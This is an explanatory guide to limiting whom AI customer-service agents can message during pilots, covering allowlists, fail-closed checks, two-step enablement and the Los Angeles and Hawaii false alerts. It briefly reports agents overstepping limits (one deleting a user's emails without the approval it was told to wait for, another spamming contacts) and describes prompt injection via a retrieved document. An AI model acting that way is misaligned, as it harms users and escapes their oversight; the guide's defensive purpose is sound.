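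The test messages and the allowlist are the steps that most directly protect customers from wrong answers, but both appear to be optional. 360dialog lists the errors a business may get when enabling the agent. The errors cover unaccepted terms, missing payment, an ineligible type of business, a number without an agent, and conflicts over which system should answer. None is for skipping the tests or the allowlist, so a business that met the other conditions could apparently open the agent to all its customers without having read any of its replies.

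Zernio also reports that Meta deliberately lets a business do everything through software except accept the terms and attach a payment method. The business must do those two things itself, though an AI assistant may decide that the agent is ready for the public.

These requirements still have some value. The person who holds the company card may not be the programmer who set up the agent, and may ask what the agent is for before paying. This brings a second person into the decision only once, because after the card is on file, the programmer can narrow the audience and widen it again without asking anyone.

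The documentation conflicts on what happens when a business with no payment method tries to open the agent to everyone. 360dialog says the request returns an error. Zernio says Meta accepts the request but delivers none of the agent's messages. Meta's pricing notice, last updated on 28 September, states that widening the audience to EVERYONE "requires a payment method" and that Meta won't deliver the agent's messages without one. It doesn't specify whether the request fails, so it fits both accounts. Meta may also have changed the behaviour, since 360dialog reports that it replaced most unexplained errors with specific ones during October.

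Customers get no messages from the agent whether Meta returns an error or silently accepts the request, but an error is much better for the shop. If Meta silently accepts the request, the settings will show that the agent is on for everyone, and staff may leave customers to it when it is answering nobody. Adding a card would then presumably start delivery to every customer at once, so an accountant trying to fix a billing problem could launch the agent by accident. The shop can avoid this by keeping the audience at ALLOWLISTED_ONLY until the card is in place. After opening the agent to everyone, an employee can check whether it replies to a phone that was never on the allowlist.

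## Pilot allowlists: who may send and who may be messaged

A *recipient allowlist* names the only people the system may message, such as the 20 customers the boot shop lists with Meta. An *account allowlist* names the only deploying businesses or staff users that the vendor allows to use the system.

A short account allowlist can expose many people to a fault. Suppose a vendor with 10,000 shops picks twelve for a pilot. Eleven of them have 3,000 customers each, and the twelfth is a chain with a million. The vendor has admitted only 0.12% of its shops, but its system can message 1,033,000 people. If the vendor also limits each shop to 20 named recipients, that number falls to 240.

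Limiting the number of users does not limit who the agent can message. Chris Boyd was the only user of his copy of OpenClaw, and by his account it still spammed random contacts. A chain that describes its pilot as "two members of staff" leaves out how many customers those two can reach through the agent.

The account allowlist is still useful because, with only twelve shops, the vendor can choose ones with enough staff to take over chats and can call all of them if something goes wrong. But the vendor rarely knows which of a shop's customers would forgive a mistake, so the shop is better placed to write the list of recipients.

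### Blocklists, waitlists, percentages and consent

Businesses use several other controls that are easy to confuse with an allowlist.

| Control | What it contains | What happens to a customer it doesn't name |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient allowlist | People the system may message | The system doesn't message her |
| Blocklist | People the system must not message | The system may message her |
| Waitlist | People or businesses that have asked for access | Nothing, and those on the list have no access yet either |
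| Random percentage | No names, only a share such as 1% | Chance decides |
| Consent record | People who have agreed to receive messages | The business has no record of her permission |

The difference between an allowlist and a blocklist matters most for addresses that nobody expected. Nylas, a company that connects software to email accounts, warns that a model may invent an address or pick one up from a forwarded conversation that an attacker controls. An allowlist excludes these addresses automatically, but a shop can't add them to a blocklist in advance. A blocklist is still worth keeping alongside the allowlist for customers who have asked the shop to stop messaging them.

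A random 1% of the chain's million customers is 10,000 people, whom staff couldn't name without looking them up, so it is hard to warn them or choose tolerant ones. Staff could hand-pick a group instead, but its results may not hold for other customers. The shop also needs a customer's consent to message her, and adding her number to the allowlist doesn't provide it. The system should message only customers who are on the allowlist and have consented, so signing up for a newsletter doesn't by itself put someone in the pilot.

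### Checking a message before it goes

A program can enforce a recipient allowlist with a short procedure, which it runs each time the agent tries to send something:

```
to send a message:
    recipients = every address in "to", "cc" and "bcc"
    if there are no recipients:
        log "no recipient" and refuse

    list = read the allowlist
    if the list cannot be read:
        log "no list" and refuse

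    for each address in recipients:
        person = resolve(address)
        if person is unknown:
            log "cannot identify" and refuse
        if person is not on the list:
            log "not listed" and refuse

    deliver the message
    log "sent"
```

A refusal stops the whole message, including the copies to people who are on the list. *Resolving* an address means working out whose it is. Simple systems skip this step and compare the address itself with the entries on the list. They should at least standardize the address first, as Nylas' sample code does by removing stray spaces and converting capitals to lowercase. Otherwise, a customer who types her address with a capital letter may be left out of the pilot.

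The procedure *fails closed*, meaning it sends nothing when a setting or list is missing, unreadable or wrong. Nylas' own service does too. According to its reference documentation, if a temporary fault prevents the service from evaluating a blocking rule, the service blocks the message and returns an error indicating that the program can try again later. When a rule does block the message, the service returns a different error, because trying again won't help.

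The log matters because a refusal can mean that staff forgot to list a customer or that the agent tried to write to a stranger. If the boot shop finds forty refusals on the first morning, an employee should read them before adding anyone to the list. Nylas records each evaluation, including the addresses it considered and the rules that matched.

If a reply to a customer asking about late boots is blocked, the shop still has to answer her. Nylas doesn't store a sent copy of a blocked message, so the shop's program needs to keep the text and pass the conversation to staff.

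The program should check the allowlist immediately before delivery, even if it already did so when the agent wrote the message. Suppose the agent writes a follow-up at eleven and schedules it for three, and the customer asks to leave the pilot at noon. If the program checked only at eleven, it would still send the follow-up.

### Where the simple check goes wrong

An empty allowlist should mean that the system may message nobody, as it does in the procedure above, but some products treat it differently. *How do I set up allowlists and blocklists?*, a guide from AgentMail, which provides email inboxes for AI agents, explains that an allowlist takes effect as soon as it has an entry. If the boot shop sets up the inbox on Monday and adds its customers to the list on Tuesday, its agent can apparently email anyone until then.

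Deleting the last name would presumably remove the limit as well, and the employee who deletes it may think she is closing the pilot. A shop that uses such a product can keep one employee's address on the list permanently so the list is never empty.

PraisonAI, a toolkit for building AI agents, has a similar gap. If a developer sets no policy on where an agent may send messages, the toolkit permits every destination so that programs written before the feature existed keep working. A developer who does set a policy must still change its default from "allow" to "deny" to get an allowlist. Once a policy is in place, the toolkit blocks a message if the policy check crashes.

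Suppose a customer writes in and copies her sister, who isn't in the pilot. If the program checks only the main recipient, a reply to all will reach the sister too. The procedure above avoids this by checking every address.

It is surprisingly easy to get this wrong with general-purpose rules. Barraclough, in *Agent Rules and Policies*, a guide on Nylas' website, offers an "outbound allowlist" for two domains, trusted.com and internal.org. (A domain is the part of an email address after the @ sign.) The rule blocks a message if *any* of these conditions is true:

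- The recipient's domain is not trusted.com.
- The recipient's domain is not internal.org.

A message to someone at trusted.com meets the condition about internal.org, so the rule would block it. Requiring *all* the conditions to be true fixes that problem but creates another. Nylas' reference documentation defines "is not" as true only when no recipient matches the value. One approved recipient is therefore enough to make a condition false, and the message goes to everybody on it. If the service follows that definition, the two versions work like this:

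| Recipients of the message | Correct result | Block if any condition is true | Block if all conditions are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person at trusted.com | Send | Block | Send |
| One stranger | Block | Block | Block |
| One person at trusted.com and one stranger | Block | Block | Send |
| One person at each approved domain | Send | Send | Send |

The "any" version is the less dangerous mistake, because a shop that copied it would see almost all its messages fail and look for the reason. The "all" version would pass most tests and then allow a message to the sister. The boot shop could use the "all" version safely if its program never put more than one person on a message. It could also check each address in its own code, as Nylas' sample program does.

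For replies, Nylas also suggests taking the recipients from the incoming email's "from" and "reply-to" fields, never from the model. This prevents an instruction hidden in the email's text from making the agent add a recipient. But the sender can put any address in the "reply-to" field, so the program should still check the recipients against the allowlist.

The entries on a PraisonAI list are destinations, such as a named channel in Slack, a workplace chat service, or the conversation in which the agent received the request. Listing a channel lets the agent message everyone in it, including people who join later. For a pilot limited to named customers, the program would have to check every member each time it sends a message, or the shop could keep the agent out of group chats.

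A domain entry has the same weakness. Nylas' sample program checks domains by default, which suits an agent that deals with one corporate client. The boot shop's customers probably use Gmail and other public email services. An entry for gmail.com would admit anyone with a Gmail address, so the shop needs to list full addresses.

Mobile operators reassign numbers that people have given up. If a customer on the allowlist changes her number in March and somebody else receives the old one in June, the check will still pass because the number is still on the list, and a stranger will get messages about her orders. This is unlikely in a three-week pilot, but the chance grows as the list ages. The shop can give every entry an expiry date and ask the customer to confirm her number before renewing it.

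The same customer may write from a WhatsApp number, a work email address and a personal one. If only her personal address is on the allowlist, the agent will ignore messages from her work address, but staff can answer them. It is worse if she asks to leave the pilot and an employee deletes only one of her listed addresses, because the agent may keep writing to the other. Matching each address to a customer record before checking the allowlist prevents this, as long as the shop has linked her addresses correctly.

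A customer may also be on two conflicting lists. AgentMail checks an inbox's list before the organisation's and stops if it finds a match. If a shop blocks a customer across the organisation after a complaint but leaves her on the pilot inbox's allowlist, the agent could apparently keep emailing her. PraisonAI's order is safer because an entry that forbids a destination always overrides one that permits it.

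An allowlist can also block messages to people the business wants to reach. Nylas acknowledges that a fixed list would hinder a sales agent meant to contact any prospect, and recommends a volume limit and human approval instead. That advice is reasonable for permanent use, but a pilot is meant to be small, so even a sales agent can start with 200 named prospects. The company can drop the list later.

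### Prompt, application or sending service

A business can put the limit in the agent's instructions, in its own program or in the service that delivers the messages.

The easiest way to limit messages to pilot customers is to write "only message customers in the pilot" in the *prompt*, the instructions given to the model. The agent may well follow that rule most of the time, but its input also includes other text, such as emails from strangers, that can contain conflicting instructions. PraisonAI's documentation describes a retrieved document that contains an instruction to send sensitive data to an executives' channel. Even a well-meant request can lead the agent to break the rule. A customer might ask it to send a copy to her husband, and it might comply in order to be helpful. Summer Yue's agent deleted her emails despite instructions to wait for her approval.

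OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, recommends in *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* that the systems an AI model uses should check every request and decide whether it is allowed. Google gives app developers the same advice in Android Developers' *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities*. Both are expert advice and neither reports an experiment, but the reasoning is hard to fault, because a program that compares an address with a list gets the same result however persuasive the email was. The sentence in the prompt is still worth including, since it should reduce the number of messages the program has to refuse.

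A check in the *application*, the business's own program, is therefore much better than one in the prompt. Nylas recommends requiring the agent to send everything through a single function. This function can use information that an email service lacks, such as whether the customer has an open order. It can also perform a *dry run*, in which the agent chooses recipients and writes a message but the program sends nothing. Nylas suggests at least 14 days of dry runs, with a person reading the list of intended recipients to catch mistakes that a domain list misses, such as the wrong person at the right company.

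The function controls only the messages that pass through it. Suppose a colleague writes a separate program that emails everyone with a late order each night, using text the agent writes. If that program contacts the email service directly, nothing checks the recipients against the pilot list.

A check at the sending service covers both programs. AgentMail applies its send lists to replies, forwards and saved drafts as well as new messages, and refuses any message to a person who isn't allowed. Nylas added a comparable feature in 2026. Its *Outbound restrictions for Agent Accounts* describes rules that check both visible and hidden recipients and can reject a message before it reaches the email provider.

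These rules can also distinguish a new message from a reply, so a shop could let its agent reply to customers but never start contact. The service tells them apart by technical markers in the message, and it counts an email with a reply marker as a reply even if the recipient's address is new. The shop should therefore also check the recipients.

Nylas' documentation is unclear about how widely a rule applies. In its main reference, rules attach to a "workspace", a group of agent accounts. But Nylas' *Rules* describes outbound rules as currently applying across the whole sending application, as does Nylas' advice on agent policies. If the wider scope is correct, a rule meant for the pilot agent could also block an older agent that sends receipts. The shop can check by sending a harmless test message from each agent.

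Some risks remain wherever the sending service sits:

- **Other channels.** A limit on email does nothing about text messages or WhatsApp, so an agent with access to all three needs a check on each.
- **Control of the list.** AgentMail and Nylas both let a program edit the lists. If the agent can use the same access key, it could add a stranger and then write to him. The agent's key should have no power to change the list.
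- **The message itself.** An allowlist will happily pass a wrong delivery date to the right customer.

A careful business would check messages in both the application and the service. The application can check whether a message makes sense for a particular customer that day, while the service catches messages that bypass the application.

### Amazon's sandboxes

AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, has long limited whom new customers can email, for reasons unrelated to AI. New accounts on its Simple Email Service (SES), which sends email for other companies' software, start in a *sandbox*, a restricted mode for testing. According to AWS's *Request production access (Moving out of the Amazon SES sandbox)*, an account in the sandbox can send only to email addresses and domains that the business has verified, or to a simulated mailbox. It can send at most 200 messages in 24 hours and one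 per second.

The other features mostly work as usual, so the boot shop could try out its whole agent in the sandbox. The restriction on recipients also applies to anyone the shop has authorised to send on its behalf. The same limit would apply to a colleague's nightly program if it used the same account and region.

The sandbox for text messages is smaller. AWS allows up to ten verified phone numbers and one dollar of spending a month. To verify a number, AWS sends a code to it, so the shop can't add a customer's phone unless she reads the code back. That is a better safeguard than a list where an employee can type in any number, but it only proves who has the phone that day, and someone else could have it in a year. The shop must also wait 24 hours after adding a number before deleting it, so if a customer changes her mind within the hour, her number stays verified and the shop has to rely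 on its own program to avoid messaging her.

To leave the email sandbox, the business tells AWS what kind of mail it plans to send, gives its website address, and ticks a box agreeing to email only people who have explicitly asked for it. AWS gives an initial response within 24 hours. This outside review is more than Meta requires before a shop opens its agent to every customer. But the form covers only the sender and the type of mail, and doesn't require evidence that an AI agent gives correct answers.

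Once AWS approves the request, the business can email any recipient instead of only a handful of verified addresses, although it must still verify the addresses it sends *from*. If the boot shop wants to limit its next stage to 500 named customers, it needs its own allowlist.

Sandbox status also differs between AWS regions, the separate locations from which AWS runs its services. A company may be approved to send receipts from one region while it tests an agent in another that is still in the sandbox. If a programmer mistakenly enters the approved region in the agent's settings, and the agent's access key works there, the limit on recipients no longer applies.

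AWS introduced these limits to prevent fraud and protect senders' reputations. They show that a large sending service can enforce a recipient allowlist by default, but not how well one would work for an AI pilot.

### The Los Angeles evacuation alert

A limit on recipients can also be lost between the program where someone sets it and the service that delivers the message, as happened with ordinary emergency alert software in Los Angeles County on 9 January 2025.

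Large wildfires had been burning for two days when a new one, the Kenneth Fire, broke out in western Los Angeles County. Officials prepared an evacuation warning for phones nearby. The county's *Emergency Alert Sent in Error* (2025), issued the same day, explained that the warning was only for residents of Calabasas, Agoura Hills and the West Hills community of Los Angeles. The warning reached nearly 10 million county residents and some people in neighbouring counties.

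The county used software from Genasys. An official selects zones on a map, and the software turns them into a *polygon*, an outline of the area that should receive the alert. It then passes the alert to IPAWS, the federal system that sends warnings to mobile phones. A Genasys employee said in CBS News' *Company behind incorrect evacuation alert in Los Angeles*, "If you're in the polygon, you're going to get an alert." The polygon therefore works as a recipient allowlist based on location instead of names.

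Robert Garcia, a congressman from Long Beach, investigated the error and published a report in May. He found that officials had coded the alert correctly for the smaller area, but the location was not saved to the federal channel (Insurance Journal, 2025). Without a saved location, the system failed open. *Congressman Robert Garcia Releases Oversight Report on Lessons From Kenneth Fire* (2025), his office's summary, adds that the software didn't warn the county that the polygon was missing or that the alert would go to everyone.

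The reason the polygon went missing is less certain. Garcia's office called it a software failure. Genasys rejected that description, noting that the alert had the right target area in every other channel. According to the summary, Genasys believes a network disruption during the fires was the cause. In a letter to Garcia, Los Angeles County (2025) wrote that Genasys had traced the problem to version 2 of its user interface but had been unable to reproduce it.

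Garcia's report suggested that an independent review the county had already ordered might examine the company's explanation. The finished 130-page review didn't mention the false alert, according to KNX News' *L.A. County report on fire alerting ignores major glitch during emergency*. One county official said it covered only two other fires.

Genasys may be right about the network, but the software would still be partly at fault. Networks often fail in a disaster, and a program that loses its list of recipients shouldn't default to contacting everybody. The boot shop's program could fail in the same way if it passed a message and a list to a bulk email service, and the service received only the message.

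Failing closed can do harm in an emergency, however. If the software had refused to send an alert without a polygon, people near the fire might have waited longer for a warning. With the new safeguard that the county described, the software instead warns the official when an alert is about to go to the whole county and lets the official decide whether to send it. The choice is much easier for a shop, because nobody is in danger if a message about boots arrives an hour late.

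Officials cancelled the alert after 2 minutes and 47 seconds and sent a correction about 20 minutes later, but the alert had already reached millions of phones. Its wording made things worse. As the Long Beach Post reported, the message announced a warning for "your area", and Garcia's report suggested naming Calabasas and Agoura Hills instead, which would have shown someone forty miles away that the warning was for other people.

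The boot shop can borrow that idea by having its agent include the order number in each delivery message, so that a stranger who received one by mistake would realise it wasn't meant for her. The agent should leave out the customer's home address, which the stranger doesn't need to know.

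## Two-step enablement: why one switch is not enough

An allowlist limits who can receive an agent's messages. A business also has to control whether the agent may send any at all. If a single on/off setting controls this, a careless click or a wrong line in a settings file can start the agent writing to customers.

*Two-step enablement* is a design in which a system can message customers only when two separate settings have been deliberately turned on. The term is descriptive, not an established standard. Revenue.io and Customer.io sell products that work roughly this way, but they list the settings without naming the design.

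### Two settings that must both be on

Programmers call this arrangement a *logical AND*, because the answer is "yes" only if both inputs are. The boot shop's program could apply it each time the agent has a message ready:

```
if agent_enabled is exactly "on"
and customer_sending is exactly "on":
    deliver the message
otherwise:
    keep it for staff
    log which setting blocked it
```

Requiring an exact match makes the check fail closed. If someone deletes a setting or types "onn", the program keeps the message for staff. With a looser check, an employee who types "false" into a settings file could turn sending on, because Python and JavaScript treat any text that isn't empty as true when a program uses it as a condition.

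The settings must also be separate, so that changing one does not change the other. Meta's two settings for its WhatsApp agent only partly meet this requirement, because a single request can change both. Someone must turn each setting on deliberately, so one that the vendor ships switched on does not add a step.

A second setting also makes it more likely that the business will silence the agent by mistake. If each setting is wrongly off one time in 100, independently of the other, an agent with one setting is wrongly silent 1% of the time and an agent with two is wrongly silent almost 2% of the time. This does little harm when staff know they have to answer the customers themselves, but more when they think the agent is answering, so the program should log the setting that blocked the message.

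### Confirmation boxes, second people and single messages

A *confirmation box* is a window where someone who has just clicked a button must confirm the click. It can prevent an accidental click from taking effect, but it stores no setting of its own. Once she clicks "yes", the system is on, and only one switch can turn it off.

The wording of a confirmation box affects how many mistakes it can catch. Liferay, a software company, tells designers to state exactly what the user is confirming and not to write generic questions such as "Are you sure?" Elastic's *Confirmation prompts* recommends putting the number of affected items on the button, for example "Invite 3 users" instead of "Send invite". If the boot shop's button read "Let the agent message 3,000 customers", an employee who thought she was working in the test shop might stop.

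Two-step enablement is also different from approval by two people. The crew of an American Minuteman nuclear missile must turn two keys at the same time, and the slots are too far apart for one person to reach both. With two-step enablement, one employee can turn on both settings unless the business gives control of each to a different person.

Two-step enablement also differs from per-message approval because once both settings are on, messages can go out without anyone reviewing them first. A cautious shop could use all of these controls together during its first week.

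Jotform, a company best known for online forms, also lets organisations build AI agents that answer customers by text message. Its *How to Enable SMS Agent Creation Organization-wide from the Admin Console* (2025) tells an administrator to switch on a toggle marked "SMS Agent" and then click "Yes, Enable" in the window that appears.

Those two clicks are one step with a confirmation. The same person makes both within seconds, and together they change a single setting.

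The term "two-step enablement" better fits the whole process. The organisation must already have allowed its users to create AI agents, and a user must assign a phone number to an agent before it can text anyone. Turning the SMS setting off makes existing text agents unreachable, and an agent with no number can't text even when the setting is on.

A phone number is equipment and not a permission, but it is hard to give one to a texting agent without meaning the agent to text. A more serious weakness is that once the administrator has turned on the SMS setting, everyone in the organisation can create text agents, so the second decision may fall to an employee who knows little about what the first one allowed.

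### Revenue.io's automatic texts

Revenue.io sells software that takes salespeople through a *sequence*, a series of scheduled actions such as emails and texts to a lead. An employee normally approves each text, but in the automatic version the texts go out on schedule without approval. The software fills in templates with details such as the lead's name, so an AI model doesn't have to write anything, but the business has to make the same decision about whether to send messages without human approval.

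According to Revenue.io's *Enable Automatic SMS*, automatic texting is off by default for every account. Only Revenue.io's support staff can enable it, after the customer's administrator submits a request. The administrator can then switch it off for the whole account at any time and choose which users may build automatic texts into a sequence. Choosing these users limits who can create the texts but not who receives them, so it does not replace a recipient allowlist.

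Revenue.io doesn't specify whether the administrator's account-wide switch starts on or off once support has acted. If it starts on, the administrator's only deliberate step is to give a user access, and the user then has to add an automatic text to a sequence. In both cases, Revenue.io's staff and the customer must each act before the texts can start.

Having two companies control the switches is an advantage because a programmer at the customer can't write a script that sets both, and the support staff have a chance to ask what the customer plans to do. But they act because the administrator asked them to, so their step may amount to doing what she says. Revenue.io recommends a careful pilot but doesn't describe any test that a customer must pass first.

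The recommended pilot starts with one or two trusted administrators. Before any sequence goes live, the customer sets up a scheduled report of failed texts, broken down by sequence and phone number, with alerts when failures pass a chosen level. The first recipients should be people who typed their own mobile number into a web form, because they have agreed to be contacted and the number is probably right. Revenue.io suggests watching the reports for one to two weeks before texting anyone else.

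Automatic texting is also easy to stop. When the administrator switches it off, every automatic text in progress immediately becomes a manual one that an employee has to approve. This is better than dropping the texts, although a business with thousands in progress would suddenly have to approve them all.

### Customer.io's agent in Slack

Customer.io sells software that businesses use to send email and other messages to their customers, often through automations that run for months. Its AI agent can build these automations, and staff can give it instructions in Customer.io or Slack. The agent can create drafts by default. It can't change *live data*, which includes running automations and customer groups in use, and it can't delete people's profiles or trigger a mass message.

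To change live data from Slack, the agent needs two settings and an approval. Customer.io's *AI settings*, last updated in November 2026, describes the first setting, "Edit live data", which only an account administrator can turn on. The second, "Allow live-data edits in Slack", is in a different part of the account. *Use the Customer.io agent in Slack* explains that the second setting has no effect while the first is off. The Slack settings can be stricter than the general ones but never looser.

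With both settings on, the agent still pauses before each change to live data and posts a card in Slack. The card describes the change, lists the permissions the agent requests and names the part of the account it will work in. If someone clicks "Approve", the agent has about five minutes to make that change and no other. If someone clicks "Deny", it carries on without the change.

Suppose the boot shop's marketing assistant asks the agent in Slack to add a discount to the email sent to customers who abandon a purchase. A card appears in the channel, and she clicks "Approve" herself. The rules allow this because anyone with a linked account and access to that part of Customer.io may approve. If she is also the administrator who turned on both settings, one person has made all three decisions.

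The approval also covers a change to a running automation, not each message it sends. By approving one edit, she may alter the email that thousands of customers receive over the following year. A wrong discount would reach all of them, and the agent would never post another card about it.

Customer.io's *Ask the agent*, by contrast, describes an agent with two modes that become available once "Edit live data" is on. In "Ask", the default, the user approves each change. In "Auto", a separate AI model compares each proposed change with what the user wanted and approves those that match. The agent can send live messages on its own only if an administrator has turned on "Edit live data" and the user has switched to "Auto". This is a clear case of two-step enablement, and different people often take the two steps.

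Other AI tools, such as Claude and ChatGPT, can connect to a Customer.io account through MCP, a standard way of linking AI tools to other software. These tools have a separate switch, and according to *Get started with the Customer.io MCP server*, the user must also approve a permission called "write:live" before the tools can send messages.

This system doesn't cover Customer.io's command-line tool, a program that people or AI agents operate by typing commands. The tool can do whatever its access token allows, whether "Edit live data" is on or off.

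| How the AI reaches Customer.io | What it needs before it can change live data |
|---|---|
| Agent in the app, "Ask" mode | "Edit live data", then a user's approval of each change |
| Agent in the app, "Auto" mode | "Edit live data" and the user's choice of "Auto", then an AI model's approval of each change |
| Agent in Slack | "Edit live data" and "Allow live-data edits in Slack", then a person's approval of the specific change |
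| Outside AI tool through MCP | "Allow MCP to edit live data" and the user's grant of a live permission |
| Command-line tool | An access token with enough permission |

The last row could easily surprise an administrator who turns off "Edit live data" in an emergency, expecting to stop all AI changes. An AI coding tool with a powerful token could continue to work, and so could an outside tool with its own switch on. *Service accounts*, another part of Customer.io's documentation, notes that the command-line tool can request a read-only session, so a shop can restrict it, but the administrator has to know that the tool is in use.

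### Mistakes that a second setting can catch

The boot shop could turn its agent on by accident in at least four ways:

- It opens a store in Ireland and copies the settings file from its British one, which says that sending is on.
- A software update adds a function for messaging customers who have gone quiet, and the vendor ships it switched on.
- A programmer turns sending on in a test copy with invented customers, then moves the settings to the real shop without changing them back.
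- An employee in a hurry clicks the wrong toggle.

A second setting stops all of these if the same mistake can't also turn it on. If the second setting is in the vendor's records rather than the copied file, the Irish agent sends no messages until someone asks the vendor to enable it. If both settings are in the file, copying it turns on both, so the second gives no protection.

Adding more switches doesn't help if someone makes the same bad decision at each one. Suppose the owner tries the agent on five easy questions, concludes that it is ready, and turns on the first setting on Monday and the second on Tuesday. Both settings are as she intended. The day between might have helped if she had spent it reading more of the agent's answers, but the settings don't require that.

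The switches also can't catch errors in the agent's answers. An agent that has the wrong returns period will misinform customers whether it takes one setting or two to turn it on. The switches can't catch bad contact details either. Revenue.io calls phone data the biggest risk in automatic texting, because many companies have landlines stored as mobile numbers. It advises customers to keep failed texts below 5% a day, since Twilio, which carries the texts, may flag an account with too many failures. Flagged accounts are often suspended, and restoring one can take weeks.

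The order of steps in a Revenue.io sequence can also cause trouble, even when every permission is correct. A business converting an old sequence should place the automatic text before the manual one, then delete the manual one after checking that the new text works. If the automatic text comes second, the lead gets one text from the salesperson and then another from the software, which is annoying.

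### Multiplying one in a hundred

Let *p* be the chance that a switch is on when it should be off. Suppose it is 1 in 100 for each of two switches. If the errors are independent, meaning that one switch being wrong makes the other no more likely to be wrong, the chance that both are wrongly on is

*p* × *p* = 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000.

Suppose a vendor has 10,000 shops that should all be off, and each switch has a 1% chance of being on by mistake. With one switch, about 100 agents would wrongly be able to send messages, compared with about one if sending required two independent switches.

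But errors often share a cause. One script may set both switches, or one employee may misread an instruction and change both. Let *β* be the share of each switch's errors that come from a shared cause of this kind. The chance that both are wrongly on is then about

*βp* + ((1 − *β*)*p*)².

The first term is the chance that the shared cause turns on both switches. Each switch also has a (1 − *β*)*p* chance of being turned on by a separate error, and squaring this gives the chance that both are turned on by coincidence. The sum double-counts cases where the shared cause and both separate errors occur, but these are too rare to matter here.

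If a tenth of the errors have a shared cause, *β* is 0.1, and the formula gives

0.1 × 0.01 + (0.9 × 0.01)² = 0.001 + 0.000081 = 0.001081, or about 1 in 925.

The vendor now has about eleven agents able to message customers when they shouldn't be, instead of one. The shared cause accounts for ten of them, and coincidence for less than one.

| Share of errors with a shared cause | Chance that both switches are wrongly on |
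|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 5,050 |
| 10% | 1 in 925 |
| 50% | 1 in 199 |
| All | 1 in 100 |

Even at 1 in 925, two switches are about nine times safer than one, so the second is well worth having. A third would add very little if the same script could set all three, lowering the chance only from 1 in 925 to 1 in 999. Keeping two switches and halving the share of errors with a shared cause would lower it to about 1 in 1,694. A vendor that wants more protection should therefore stop any one script, request or person from changing both settings before considering more switches.

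The figures of one in 100 and a tenth are invented. A vendor could estimate its own by checking its accounts every month and counting how often one setting is wrongly on and how often both are.

Those checks can also catch a single switch that is wrongly on. The agent sends nothing in that case, so no customer complains and the error can last for months. During that time the business has one working switch while believing it has two, and its risk is back to 1 in 100.

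A switch left on for a good reason can also stop being a safeguard. If an administrator turned on Customer.io's "Edit live data" last spring for the agent in the app, anyone who now turns on the Slack setting completes the second step, perhaps without knowing that the first switch is already on. The approval card remains, but the administrator did not turn on the first switch with Slack in mind.

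### The missile alert in Hawaii

On 13 January 2018, an officer at the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency sent a false alert during a drill, telling people across Hawaii that a ballistic missile was on its way and that they should take shelter. The officer had clicked "yes" in a confirmation box before the alert went out.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American communications regulator, investigated, and *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii* (Wiley, 2018) presented its preliminary findings two weeks later. The night supervisor had decided to run an unannounced drill as the day shift took over. The day supervisor thought the drill was for the outgoing officers, so nobody was supervising the incoming ones when it began at 8:05.

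Three officers heard a recorded message over a speakerphone. It began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise", but it also contained "this is not a drill", which was against the agency's procedure. The officer at the alert terminal later wrote that he had heard only that sentence and believed the threat was real. His colleagues heard "exercise" and understood that it was a drill.

At 8:07 the officer chose the live missile alert from a menu that listed test and live alerts together. A prompt asked, "Are you sure that you want to send this Alert?" It used the same wording for tests and real alerts, and didn't repeat the text of the message. He clicked "yes", and a minute later his own phone sounded. The agency cancelled the alert at 8:12, which stopped further transmission but couldn't remove the alert from phones that had already received it. The agency didn't send a correction through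 the same systems until 8:45.

The prompt was bad, and it would have done little to warn an officer who thought he was sending a test. But Wiley acknowledged that the FCC couldn't yet judge whether the officer had believed in the threat or had chosen the live alert by accident, because he refused to speak to investigators. The final report concluded that he had believed in the threat, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC’s final report on false missile alert cites human error*. If that is right, even a prompt that read "Send a LIVE missile alert to everyone in Hawaii?" would have failed, because an officer who believed that a missile was coming would still have clicked "yes".

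Two switches under the same officer's control would not have prevented the false alert, because he would have turned on both. The agency needed a second officer to sign off. In *Hawaii False Missile Alert*, McGinnis (2018), the FCC's deputy chief of public safety, told a Senate committee that this would have prevented the alert, since only one employee had misunderstood.

That is probably correct, but a second officer's error would not have been independent of the first, because all three officers heard the same confusing recording through the same speaker. One of the three misunderstood it that morning, and on another morning two might have. A supervisor who already knew about the drill would have been a better check than a colleague in the same room.

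The agency changed its rules within weeks. Two authorised officers must now sign in and validate every alert and every test, and supervisors must receive advance notice of drills. The agency also wrote a correction in advance for any future false alert, asked its software vendor to separate testing more clearly from live use, and suspended missile drills until it had finished its own investigation.

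The FCC's final recommendations included limiting who can edit drill messages and keeping phrases such as "This is Not a Drill" out of them. Wiley also reported that other agencies commonly use a separate application or login-screen option for live alerts, and that some alert software marks tests with colours or watermarks.

The boot shop could easily adopt most of this. If the test shop has its own login and a bright orange background, a programmer is less likely to change the real shop by mistake. If the owner must turn on one setting and the head of customer service the other, the second person can ask how many of the agent's answers the first has read. In a shop with one employee, the best substitute may be to wait a day and read more of the answers before turning on the second setting.

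Hawaii's rule could lead officers to approve messages out of habit. Two officers must validate every test as well as every real alert, so nearly all the messages they approve will be harmless.

### Habituation to prompts

*Habituation* is the tendency to respond less to something the more often one encounters it. A person who has clicked "yes" to two hundred harmless prompts may click "yes" to the next one without reading it.

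Claude Code is a tool from the AI company Anthropic in which an AI model writes and runs programs. In manual mode, it asks the user for permission before many actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts. Most of the actions are probably safe, and a careful user would approve them too, so the high approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness.

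The same announcement describes a more telling experiment. Anthropic had a research firm hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the firm replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, blocked it. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

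Anthropic published these figures while arguing for its switch from prompts to "auto mode", in which an automated check reviews each action. It reported that the check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands. The testers were also working in an artificial environment where mistakes had no consequences for them, and some may have guessed that no real harm could follow. People protecting their own customers might do better. The drop from 17% to 5% is harder to discount, although tiredness could have contributed as well as habit.

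The results also show that a human approver who approves nearly everything adds very little to an automated check. The testers blocked only six of the 116 commands that the automated check missed. Using both checks, with either able to block, would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the automated check alone. If the two checks had failed independently, the testers should have caught about 16 of the 116, so the two tended to miss the same commands.

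People also turn off prompts that annoy them. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions begin with permission checks bypassed. If a business requires approval for every trivial action by its agent, staff may turn the approvals off.

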